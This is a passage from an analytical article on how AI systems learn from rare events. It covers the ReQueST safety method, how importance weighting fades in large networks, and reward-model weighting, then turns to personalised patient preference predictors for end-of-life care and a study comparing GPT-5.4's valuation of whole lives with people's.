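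The drawback of caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge would include "a giant pot of gold". In the example above, if lava were worth 5 points, the detour would score 9 points less than the short route. An assistant that planned someone's life this way might steer her away from having a first child as well as from a house fire, because both would be unfamiliar. Caution also gives little guidance in an emergency, when every option may be unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers further questions.

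### Asking about situations that have not happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a system that has people judge hypothetical behaviour before anything goes wrong. They begin with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it so that it hits one. If one of the tracks is usually empty, someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to divert harm onto anyone will nearly always approve of the same actions. Their judgements reveal the difference only in the unlikely situation where there are people on both tracks and more on the current one.

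The ReQueST method has three stages. A program first explores an environment and learns to predict which states follow from which actions. It then uses these predictions to invent short sequences of events, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a reward model on the labels. It repeats this second stage until the user is satisfied. Finally, an agent uses the reward model to plan its actions.

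The program invents four kinds of sequence. Some are those on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. Others have the highest predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the model overrates, or the lowest, which adds examples of disasters. The fourth kind is simply as different as possible from anything the user has already labelled. In each case the program looks for a sequence τ that maximises

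J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is high for the kind of sequence being sought, and p is the sequence's predicted probability. A large λ keeps the questions realistic, while a small one allows strange but informative ones.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training, but close to it in the final test. ReQueST's reward model identified all of the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Earlier methods limited to questions about real training experience identified none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. In a car-racing game, leaving out the questions about low-reward sequences hurt performance more than leaving out any other kind, because the car rarely left the road unless the program searched for such cases.

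These results are weaker evidence than they look. Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation test so that the training experience would almost never include the trap. When they evaluated the reward models under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the older methods in this task or in one with handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse. It did outperform them in the car-racing game, where training and test conditions were the same. The users were simulated and answered from the true reward function without error. Most importantly for rare events, the experiment did not test whether ReQueST can learn how bad a disaster is. The researchers had fixed the rewards in advance, at −10 for unsafe states and 1 for good ones in the navigation task, so the labels only identified which states were unsafe.

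The method also depends on a program that can already generate the rare state. In the task with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4, but the image generator had learned from all ten. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later applied ReQueST in a three-dimensional environment, and reports about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires. The approach assumes that people can recognise unsafe states, which is reasonable for a robot near a cliff but less so for a choice between two treatments for a dying parent.

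### Why importance weights can fade

Another option, which looks simpler than inventing new examples, is to count the rare ones more often. In the opening example, this could raise the estimated weight of an emergency that was on record, but not of one that was missing. That learner was fitting only a few weights, whereas reward models are now usually neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that counting some examples more than others can stop making a difference in large networks.

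In one experiment, networks were trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using 5,000 of each and weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% when only the random starting point differed. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, but the weights clearly no longer made much difference.

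A small model has to get some examples wrong, and weights tell it which mistakes to avoid. A large network can eventually get every training example right, so it has no such trade-off to make. Its training still continues, because the usual loss for an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which never quite reaches zero. Here m is the margin, a measure of how strongly the network favours the correct answer. When m is large, the loss is almost exactly e^(−m), and counting the example k times gives

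k × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln k))

A multiplier of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500. Training keeps increasing the margins because larger margins always lower the loss further. In the long run, the boundary between the classes settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, whatever their weights.

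Earlier researchers had proved this for simple linear networks, and Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that it roughly holds for more realistic ones. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a theoretical account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

Stopping training early preserves some of a multiplier's effect. So does L2 regularisation, which penalises large values inside the network and so limits how far the margins can grow. This is the same kind of penalty as the normal prior in the opening example. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not preserve the effect. The multiplier's effect therefore depends on the length of training or the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton could offer no principled way to choose either.

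Removing some of the photographs of one animal, by contrast, made the networks label more images as the other animal. Byrd and Lipton suggest that removing examples could replace weights when the training set is large enough. But balancing a data set of 3 emergencies and 10,000 routine choices this way would leave only 3 routine choices.

The fading may also be too slow to matter in practice. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers usually stop after three or four.

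### Reward models for language systems

Chatbot developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the logit choice model, known here as Bradley-Terry. Recent work shows that weighting these choices can improve the models, provided the data contain relevant examples. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a reward model that was trained on a chatbot's early answers and becomes less accurate as the chatbot changes. They weight each old pair of answers by how much more likely the current chatbot is to produce it. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of 6. They report better results than standard methods on a summarising task and a chatbot task, without new ratings.

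Their method requires that the old chatbot could have produced every answer the new one gives. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models always meet this condition in theory, because they give every possible answer some probability above zero. But an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will not appear in any real data set. Large weights also make estimates less reliable. One term in their upper limit on the error is proportional to

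W × √(ln(2/δ)/N)

where W is the largest weight, N is the number of rated pairs, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Keeping this term constant when the largest weight rises from 1 to 10 takes 100 times as many pairs. Their weights also correct only for how often answers now occur, not for how much any of them matters to the person who receives it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does without such weights and repeatedly adapts the reward model to the chatbot's latest answers, but it too aims to follow the answers that the chatbot currently gives.

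Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, come closer to solving the problem of who chooses the multiplier. They collect a small, carefully checked set of examples of the kind they care about. They then calculate how slightly changing each ordinary example's weight would affect the reward model's performance on that set, and adjust the weights step by step. In one experiment, the ordinary data were 155,577 choices by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the checked set held 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding.

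On separate test questions from the same fields, the weighted model had a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that only discarded unhelpful examples. The weighted model's loss was 15% lower than the unweighted model's, which was therefore about 0.68. This is barely better than guessing, since a model that gave both answers a 50% chance every time would score 0.693. The weights raised the typical probability given to the preferred answer from about 51% to about 56%. This modest gain came from a small language model whose training the researchers stopped early, and early stopping is one of the conditions under which Byrd and Lipton found that weights still work.

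The result suggests that ordinary records can contain more information about an uncommon subject than standard training extracts from them. But the method needed thousands of curated examples to find the right weights, and Arena's users had asked at least some relevant questions. A researcher would probably struggle to collect thousands of reliable examples of what people want in a crisis.

*ResponseRank* (2025) addresses saturation instead. A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, so the method adds information about the preference's strength. The researchers used a data set in which four people had rated each pair, and treated agreement among raters as a sign of a strong preference. This raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 3 percentage points over ordinary training. Response times were not a useful signal. Agreement is also an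 imperfect measure of significance, since four people may all agree about a spelling mistake but disagree about whether to keep a patient alive.

There is some direct evidence that reward models are unreliable on unusual material. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that they sometimes reversed their ranking of the same two answers when the text was in African American Language instead of mainstream English. The public data sets used to train some of these models contain little text in that dialect, so rarity could explain the reversals. But other models had no public or documented training data to check, and results for a rare way of writing may not apply to rare events.

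Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, suggests that reward models process rare cases in separate internal "circuits" that receive too little training, and that developers could find these circuits and generate extra examples to strengthen them. The position paper reports no experiments, so whether such circuits exist in reward models is still a guess. Even if they do, someone would have to decide how good or bad each rare outcome is to give the generated examples target scores.

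## End-of-life care: predicting a patient's wishes from everyday records

Hospitals lack data about a patient's wishes when the patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 who has a cardiac arrest at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain, and six months later doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to continue the artificial nutrition and hydration she depends on. A woman of her age has usually left years of messages and purchase records, but she may never have made a medical decision anything like this one.

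An advance directive, which states the treatments a person would accept if she could no longer decide, might have settled the matter. But most people never write one, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. Even when a good directive exists, doctors frequently cannot get access to it if the patient completed it elsewhere, as Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) note in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*.

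The decision then usually falls to relatives. Where people value individual choice, the usual standard is substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. Some ethicists think the family's well-being should count as well. Earp and colleagues leave that dispute aside but point out that most patients care about their families, so the two standards may not often conflict deeply.

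### How well relatives predict

In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict patients' treatment wishes. The studies covered 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. In each pair, a patient said whether she would want a treatment in the scenario, and a surrogate predicted her answer. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

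Other accounts are more pessimistic about surrogates. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance. An overall accuracy of 68% is clearly better than chance, but chance is a low baseline. If 65% of patients want a treatment, predicting "yes" for everybody will be right 65% of the time, without any knowledge of the individual patients.

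These studies test whether relatives can predict a patient's answer to a hypothetical question. Researchers could check the predictions only because the patients could still speak. A husband might correctly predict his wife's questionnaire answer and still be wrong about what she would want after a real stroke.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why nobody can close this gap completely. A patient who has lost capacity can't confirm a prediction, and if she dies after doctors withhold treatment, she never will. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. They recommend comparing all methods on how well they predict the answers to hypothetical choices given by people who can still decide. Where possible, they also recommend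 studying people who are about to lose capacity and asking them again if they recover.

### Predicting from the answers of similar people

Wendler, Annette Rid and others proposed an algorithm, called a patient preference predictor, to help relatives or possibly replace them. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as each person's age, gender and insurance status. The algorithm would then find how these characteristics relate to the answers. For S, it would estimate what most young women of a similar background say about tube feeding in her condition.

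Georg Starke and colleagues published the first working example in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models: one used demographic data, one used information that hospitals are likely to have in electronic records, and one added richer information about the person's preferences.

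All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds in which the researchers fitted a model to four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest.

That figure is less impressive when compared with the share of people who want CPR. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* analysed Swiss data from the same European survey and found that 65.2% of respondents said they would want it. If the 1,811 participants were similar, predicting "yes" for all of them would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model would then have gained only about 5 percentage points from all its data, and the personal information can hardly have added more than that.

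The answers that the models predict may also be unreliable. Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive to hospital discharge after receiving CPR outside hospital, and those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want CPR. It is unclear which causes which, since people who want doctors to try everything may also prefer hopeful figures. But if false hopes do influence the answers, an accurate predictor will reproduce choices that people would change once they knew the odds. It would treat ignorance as a preference, as would a learner that saw only the final choices in the sampling experiments.

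Some philosophers object to population-based predictors even when they are accurate. On a strong version of their view, decisions for a patient should rest only on reasons and evidence she would have considered herself, and she might not have cared what other women of 26 think about feeding tubes. A patient can also have preferences about how others decide for her. S may have cared more about who decided than about which treatment they chose.

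### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues try to meet these objections with a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would start with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and fine-tune it on text by or about one patient. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small, specialised collection, so that its output reflects that collection while it keeps its general command of language.

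The collection could include emails, blog posts, social media activity, purchases, browsing histories and medical records. It could also include her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or her choices in a game that made her trade one consideration against another. If she had left few records, developers could add what her relatives think she would want. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences were.

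In 2024 the case for the P4 relied on analogies. One language model, fine-tuned on the published work of three of the proposal's authors, seemed to pick up their style and reasoning. Another, fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, answered new questions in ways convincingly similar to his. But few patients have written much about treatments such as feeding tubes, so for most of them a model would have far less relevant text to learn from than Dennett's decades of published philosophy provided.

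Purchases and casual messages will usually far outnumber statements about medical care. Earp and colleagues suggest that developers could compensate by running more training passes over the medical material than over less relevant records such as purchases. This is a form of importance weighting. Let ℓ be the loss on one item, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the item's text. If each training step is small, k passes over the medical items and one over everything else have nearly the same effect as a single pass with the loss

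Σ ℓ (other items) + k × Σ ℓ (medical items)

because each pass changes the model's internal numbers slightly in favour of the text it covers.

Suppose S left 20,000 purchases and messages. In one email, she told a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, as her uncle had. Her medical record has 50 entries, all about vaccinations, contraception and a broken wrist. All the items, medical or not, are about the same length. The table shows how each item's share of the training changes with the number of training passes over her medical record.

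| Passes over medical records | Share of training on medical records | Share of training on the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0050% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.0049% |
| 400 | 50% | 0.0025% |

The extra passes give her vaccinations much more weight and the email slightly less. Earp and colleagues' scheme assigns weights by source, but records from the same source vary enormously in significance. Most medical care is routine, and people may discuss death with a friend rather than a doctor.

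After many passes, the multiplier would probably also lose its effect, as weights did in Byrd and Lipton's large networks. Even if developers stopped training early enough to avoid this, the loss would measure only how well the model predicts wording. Since doctors write most of a medical record, more passes may partly teach the model to write like S's doctor.

Earp and colleagues say that developers should test how such adjustments affect accuracy. Developers could fine-tune models for volunteers who can still answer questions, try several multipliers and keep the one that gives the most accurate predictions. This would be a principled way to choose the multiplier, much as Driss and colleagues used a checked set of examples to weight ordinary chatbot data. However, a multiplier that suits the average volunteer might not suit S, whose most important statement might still be in an email.

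### Reading the records directly

S's family could read the email themselves. Marchegiani starts from this possibility in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) and argues that a P4 faces a dilemma. It is meant to predict accurately and to base its prediction on the patient's own values. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence, such as a conversation about life support or about a religious belief that affects treatment, relatives and doctors can examine it themselves and don't need the model. If there is no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer by filling the gap with patterns from the general text it was first trained on, which reflect what other people tend to say.

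In the second case, the P4 makes the same kind of guess as a population-based predictor, but its wording hides this. Fine-tuning may have trained it to use the patient's vocabulary and favourite phrases, so her husband could read a guess about people in general that sounds exactly like her.

Fine-tuning also loses context even when the evidence is good. The model learns from the words of a message, but may not learn whether the patient was joking, who she was writing to or when she wrote it. Marchegiani therefore proposes a patient preference retriever, which would use vector search to find relevant passages. Vector search converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The retriever would show relatives and doctors the patient's exact words with their date, source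 and circumstances, sorted into passages for and against the treatment.

In S's case, the retriever would probably find the email about her uncle, which the weighting scheme gave very little weight. Her husband and parents might still disagree about how seriously she meant it, but they would know what she wrote and when. Someone or something would still have to sort the passages, which requires some interpretation. A search could also easily miss a remark that bears on treatment but doesn't resemble a question about it.

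Marchegiani also asks why anyone who already knows which data are significant would need a language model to process them. This is less convincing as an objection to weighting, because a developer may know from tests on volunteers that personal letters are usually informative without knowing which of S's letters matter. The objection that medical records aren't always the best source is stronger, as the example shows.

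### Indirect evidence

The dilemma is harder to sustain when a patient's records contain many weak clues and no clear statement. Suppose 35% of people would refuse a treatment, which makes the odds of refusal 0.54 to 1. Suppose also that S had ten habits, such as turning down help after an injury, each of which is 1.3 times as common among people who would refuse as among those who would accept. One such habit raises the probability that she would refuse from 35% to only 41%. If the ten are independent, the odds become

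0.54 × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 7.4

and the probability rises to 88%. A relative who read about the habits one at a time might see nothing remarkable, and a search for passages about life support would probably return none of them. A model could combine them. But if all ten reflect the same underlying trait, they may together provide little more information than one, and the probability will stay near 41%.

Marchegiani considers a less favourable case, in which people who order Chinese food and watch horror films are more likely to refuse life support. She doubts that a language model would learn such correlations reliably from biased data. Even if it did, she argues, the prediction would rest on what other people want. The figure of 1.3 in the example would indeed have to come from other people. But a husband also relies on general knowledge of how attitudes go together when he infers that his wife would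 hate depending on a machine because she hated depending on nurses. Marchegiani's objection is strong against predictions based on takeaway food, which S would hardly have considered a reason to refuse treatment, but weaker against those based on a long-standing desire for independence, which S might have given as her own reason.

Results from another kind of medical choice also suggest a possibility the dilemma leaves out. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about allocating kidneys and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. But a small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted about 82% of the person's decisions when the task required a definite choice and 76% when it allowed indecision.

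The small network generalised from one person's decisions, with nothing to retrieve about the new cases and no data about other people. An individual's data can therefore be useful without containing the answer. However, the new kidney cases closely resembled the examples, whereas a decision about a feeding tube has little in common with a grocery order. The result is also awkward for the P4, because the language models failed to use information that a much simpler program could extract.

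In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues put more trust in language models. They cite a study by Park and colleagues in which models used interview transcripts to predict the interviewees' attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. That figure is the models' accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, and the models' raw accuracy was lower.

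Marchegiani adds that Park and colleagues put each transcript directly into the model's prompt, the text it reads before answering, whereas the P4 would learn from records through fine-tuning. She expects fine-tuning to be less accurate, and thinks that years of records would not fit in a prompt. A retriever could reduce the length problem by selecting passages for the model to read, and relatives could then see the prediction and its sources.

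Earp and colleagues also find the Swiss test encouraging. It supports the general idea of predicting treatment wishes, but Starke and colleagues used survey data, so their result doesn't show what a model could learn from emails and purchases. The 2026 reply accepts that irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness, can change a language model's answer. Combining answers to many versions of a question may make the prediction more stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong about the patient.

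The reply also takes up a suggestion from several commentators that largely avoids the dilemma. A P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still healthy, and she could approve it or correct any mistakes, such as a wrong guess about a feeding tube.

### Working through dilemmas in advance

Another approach is dilemma training, in which a person works through varied medical dilemmas while she can still decide, and a system learns from her choices and reasons. Hard cases are statistically useful because a choice that could equally well go either way is about 750 times as informative as one of the emergency choices in the opening example. If someone would accept CPR with an even chance of full recovery but refuse it with a 2% chance, questions about chances between those two can show how low the chance must be before she would refuse, a comparison her everyday records don't contain.

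Sim and colleagues built a small system of this kind in Singapore. They recruited 15 people aged 41 to 68 who had some experience of life-limiting illness, personally or through family. Six of them could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Each participant considered five situations and said whether she would want CPR in each:

- a sudden but treatable illness
- incurable cancer with one or two years to live
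- severe side effects that left her bedbound
- long dependence on others, with high costs and a move to a nursing home
- the last weeks of life, with relatives in disagreement

Participants first entered their preferences, such as how much cost they would tolerate. In each situation, they made a choice before seeing the recommendation from the system, which was based on the language model GPT-4o. The program then added their choices and any disagreements to the next prompt. This was closer to giving the language model a growing file on the person than to fine-tuning, because the model itself didn't change.

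The participants and the system agreed on 86.7% of the decisions, but this figure isn't comparable with the 68% for relatives. Fifteen people and five situations give at most 75 decisions, and some were probably easy to predict. A rule that recommended CPR for the treatable illness and advised against it in the last weeks of life might agree with many people without using any information about them.

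Agreement can also result from persuasion. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, told Asia Research News (*Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*) that he would "caution against reading 86.7 percent as a success metric". In about 12% of cases, a participant's first choice differed from the system's, but the participant came to accept the system's reasoning. One woman said the system gave her words for what she was feeling. Choo worries that someone who adopts a system's words may also adopt its position. That person's later statements would then be poor evidence of what they wanted before using the system.

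Five situations may also be too few. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested GPT-4 on simulated patients who chose between treatments. Given five of a patient's choices, the model correctly predicted 53% of the others. Given ten, it predicted 64%, and more examples improved this little. Accuracy was about 70% in two other experiments, and higher when the treatments differed more obviously.

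A system may learn more from people's reasons than from their choices alone. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues had a language model recommend treatments from documented patient values, and the recommendations scored best when the values were written as short narratives. These patients were also simulated, so they always had clear values for the model to find. A real patient may be undecided, or may say different things to her husband and her doctor.

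The P4 itself is changing in this direction. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, now describes an assistant that uses structured scenarios to learn how a person weighs long life, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It would show which values led to each recommendation and point out inconsistencies. This answers part of Marchegiani's complaint, since the person deliberately supplies relevant evidence and can challenge the conclusions. The project is still at the proof-of-concept stage, and it cannot help people like S who never took part.

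### Wishes that change with illness

A person who answers these dilemmas in good health may answer them differently once she is ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, which found that most patients' end-of-life wishes stay the same over time and as their health changes, but that about 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to predict.

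This limits how well any prediction from old records can match a current wish. Suppose a wish is simply "yes" or "no", and a method predicts the earlier wish with accuracy a. If 70% of people keep their wish, and the method's errors are unrelated to who changes, its accuracy for the current wish is

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a)

A perfect copy of the earlier wish would be right 70% of the time. A model that matched the best Swiss accuracy, 70.6%, would be right 58% of the time. Relatives, at 68% accuracy, would be right 57% of the time. They may do better than this because they often see the patient after she falls ill and may notice that she has changed her mind.

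Some of the apparent changes may be inconsistency rather than new wishes. If people had a settled wish but gave the opposite answer 18% of the time, about 30% would give different answers when asked twice. A model that correctly predicted everyone's settled wish would then match only about 82% of their answers. Asking the same person several times would help researchers separate inconsistency from real change and measure more fairly how well relatives predict that person's wishes.

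When a patient's wishes really change, it is unclear which ones a predictor should follow. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes what a person now wants for a future illness from what she will want once she has it. Substituted judgment, as Earp and colleagues describe it, aims to follow the values the patient held when she was last able to decide. This is workable for someone who loses capacity suddenly, as S did. But slowly advancing dementia may change a patient's wishes while she can still express them, and a model trained mostly on her healthy years would give the older wishes more weight simply because they left more records. Averaging a mother's preferences from before and after a birth creates the same problem.

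Frequent conversations would catch many of these changes, but Sim and colleagues report that people often complete an advance plan once and rarely revise it. Many don't know they can, and others return to it only when prompted by a frightening event such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues argue in *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) that predictors need to account for the clinical setting, the timing of decisions and the patient's relationships. For example, a patient may accept a ventilator for three days but not three months, and she may want her daughter to decide when to stop it.

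## Whole lives: comparing a language model's choices with people's

Medical dilemmas involve single decisions near the end of a life. Economists have also asked people which of several whole lives they would rather have. In May 2026, Abdel Haq and colleagues reported asking this of thousands of Americans and of GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. GPT-5.4 learned mainly from what people write rather than from what they buy or click. If writing gives rare events a fairer weight than behavioural data do, a model trained on it might value the parts of a life roughly as people do.

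### Choosing between finished lives

A research assistant wrote 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. Each describes one person's work, family, friendships and death, usually in three to five paragraphs. In a sample pair, one person plays folk music with her siblings, earns $83,000 a year, never marries and dies of meningitis at 73. The other is married with a household income of $124,000, fails to adopt a child and dies of pancreatic cancer at 79.

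The researchers varied several details at random. Income ranged from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical level for the occupation, age at death from 60 to 90, and year of death from 2000 to 2019. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work, and a sentence about good health appeared equally often. Because these details were random, any link between them and the choices is caused by the details themselves. Wage studies lack this random variation. As Luttmer (2024) notes in *Living Large or Long?*, they also depend on very small risks of death, which readers of the stories don't have to judge.

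People answered online in March and April 2025. For each pair, they read the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" and typically took about two minutes to choose. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any pair or failed a check for AI use. They weighted the remaining respondents to match American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. This is importance weighting with a known target. The proportions come from a government survey, so the researchers didn't have to guess the weights. The weighted sample has 2,907 people and 29,748 choices.

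The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to answer directly with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first. The researchers collected its answers before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned those results from published work.

### Separating noise from disagreement

People chose each story about half the time, so the correlation between two sets of choices is the share of pairs where they agree minus the share where they disagree.

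| Choices compared | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| A person and GPT-5.4 reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 answering directly, asked twice | 0.83 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning first, asked twice | 0.88 | 94% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. This doesn't mean it understands people better than they understand each other, because another person may choose carelessly or have unusual tastes, and consistently guessing what most people prefer would avoid both problems.

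Abdel Haq and colleagues use the correlations to separate carelessness from disagreement. They assume that each person has a settled preference in each pair but picks at random a fraction ν of the time. Her two answers are related only if neither was random, so their correlation is

(1 − ν)² = 0.489

This gives ν = 0.30, meaning that people behave as if they answered 30% of the questions at random. The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4 when it answers directly and 6% when it reasons first.

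Two different people agree with each other less often than one person agrees with herself. Carelessness alone would make these rates equal, so the researchers attribute the difference to real disagreement. They assume that the share of people who prefer a given story varies from pair to pair according to a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. On that assumption, an average of 20% of people truly prefer the less popular story.

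The remaining step estimates how often GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's preference. If it does so with probability λ and otherwise guesses, its correlation with a random person should be

λ × (1 − ν) × (1 − ν_M) × (1 − 2H)

where ν_M is the model's own noise and H is the average minority share. For direct answers this is λ × 0.699 × 0.912 × 0.592, which must equal the observed 0.326, so λ is 0.86. When GPT-5.4 reasons first, λ is 0.92.

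These are the figures behind the claim that GPT-5.4 infers the majority preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The formula also assumes that half of its guesses happen to be right, so its underlying choice would match the majority in about 93% to 96% of pairs. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 12 and 13 percentage points, and a 95% interval for the direct version runs from about 63% to above 100%.

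Matching the majority is also easier than matching an individual. Always choosing what the majority prefers would match only 71% of people's actual choices, because some people disagree with the majority and some answer carelessly, while perfect knowledge of one person's preferences would match 85% of her choices. An assistant acting for someone needs to know that person's own preferences.

To see whether personal information would make GPT-5.4's choices more accurate, the researchers told it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In a further test, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and the importance of a long life. This changed many of the model's choices but did not make them much more accurate. With all twelve facts, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33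 when GPT-5.4 reasoned first. The researchers suggest that much of the model's training text included little information about its writer, which would make it hard to learn how personal characteristics relate to preferences. Twelve facts are far less information than the years of messages a personalised patient predictor would use, but they included direct statements about what the person valued.

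### From coefficients to trade-offs

Accurate predictions of choices don't guarantee the right weights, so Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated the weights with a regression. It predicts which story someone chooses from the differences between the two stories in log income, log age at death and the other random details. It also gives each template its own value, so that an appealing career, for example, doesn't distort the weight on income. The table shows how strongly GPT-5.4 responded to three details compared with people, whose response is 1 in every row. Responses in the last two rows are divided by the income coefficient.

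| Detail | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Length of life ÷ income | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Hardship at work ÷ income | 0.69 | 1.75 |

The division matters because careless answers make people look less responsive to everything. If 30% of choices are random, every coefficient shrinks by 30%, but the ratio between two of them stays the same. The ratio is also the rate at which someone would give up income for a longer life.

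Suppose people consider a 1% longer life worth about 2% more income. They would then need about $73,000 a year to accept a life of 70 years over an otherwise identical life of 77 years at $60,000 a year. GPT-5.4's choices imply a figure of about $79,000 when it answers directly and $92,000 when it reasons first.

By both point estimates, GPT-5.4 therefore gives length of life more weight than people do, but the difference is larger than chance would easily explain only when the model reasons first. In that case, its valuation is 126% higher than people's (95% interval 39% to 214%). When it answers directly, its valuation is 44% higher (95% interval −2% to 91%). The researchers correctly say that they can't reject equality in the direct case, but an interval that barely includes zero and extends to almost double the human value is weak evidence of equality.

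For hardship at work, the direct version's valuation was 32% lower than people's and the reasoning version's was 75% higher, though neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate of people's response to good health was too uncertain for a useful comparison.

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at valuing length of life. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model identify a story's most important features, whereas trading income against years of life may depend more on intuition. A learner's score on a prediction test could therefore improve even as the weights that some decisions depend on get worse.

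Learning from text also does not always lead to errors in the same direction. The paper's appendix compares six older or smaller OpenAI models with the same people. The intervals below are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Model | Reasons first | Value of longevity relative to people's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | no | −72% | −82% to −62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | −51% | −67% to −36% |
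| GPT-4.1 | no | −31% | −54% to −7% |
| GPT-4o | no | −5% | −37% to 27% |
| o4 mini | yes | +21% | −22% to 64% |
| o3 | yes | +42% | −7% to 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | +44% | −2% to 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | +126% | 39% to 214% |

Three of the older models gave length of life significantly too little weight. All these comparisons use the same human estimate, so if that estimate is too low, every figure in the table is too high. But an error in that estimate can't explain the differences between models, where the highest valuation is about eight times the lowest. All eight sets of answers came from models that had learned from large amounts of human writing, so how the models were trained and how they answer must also matter a great deal.

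### What the stories cannot measure

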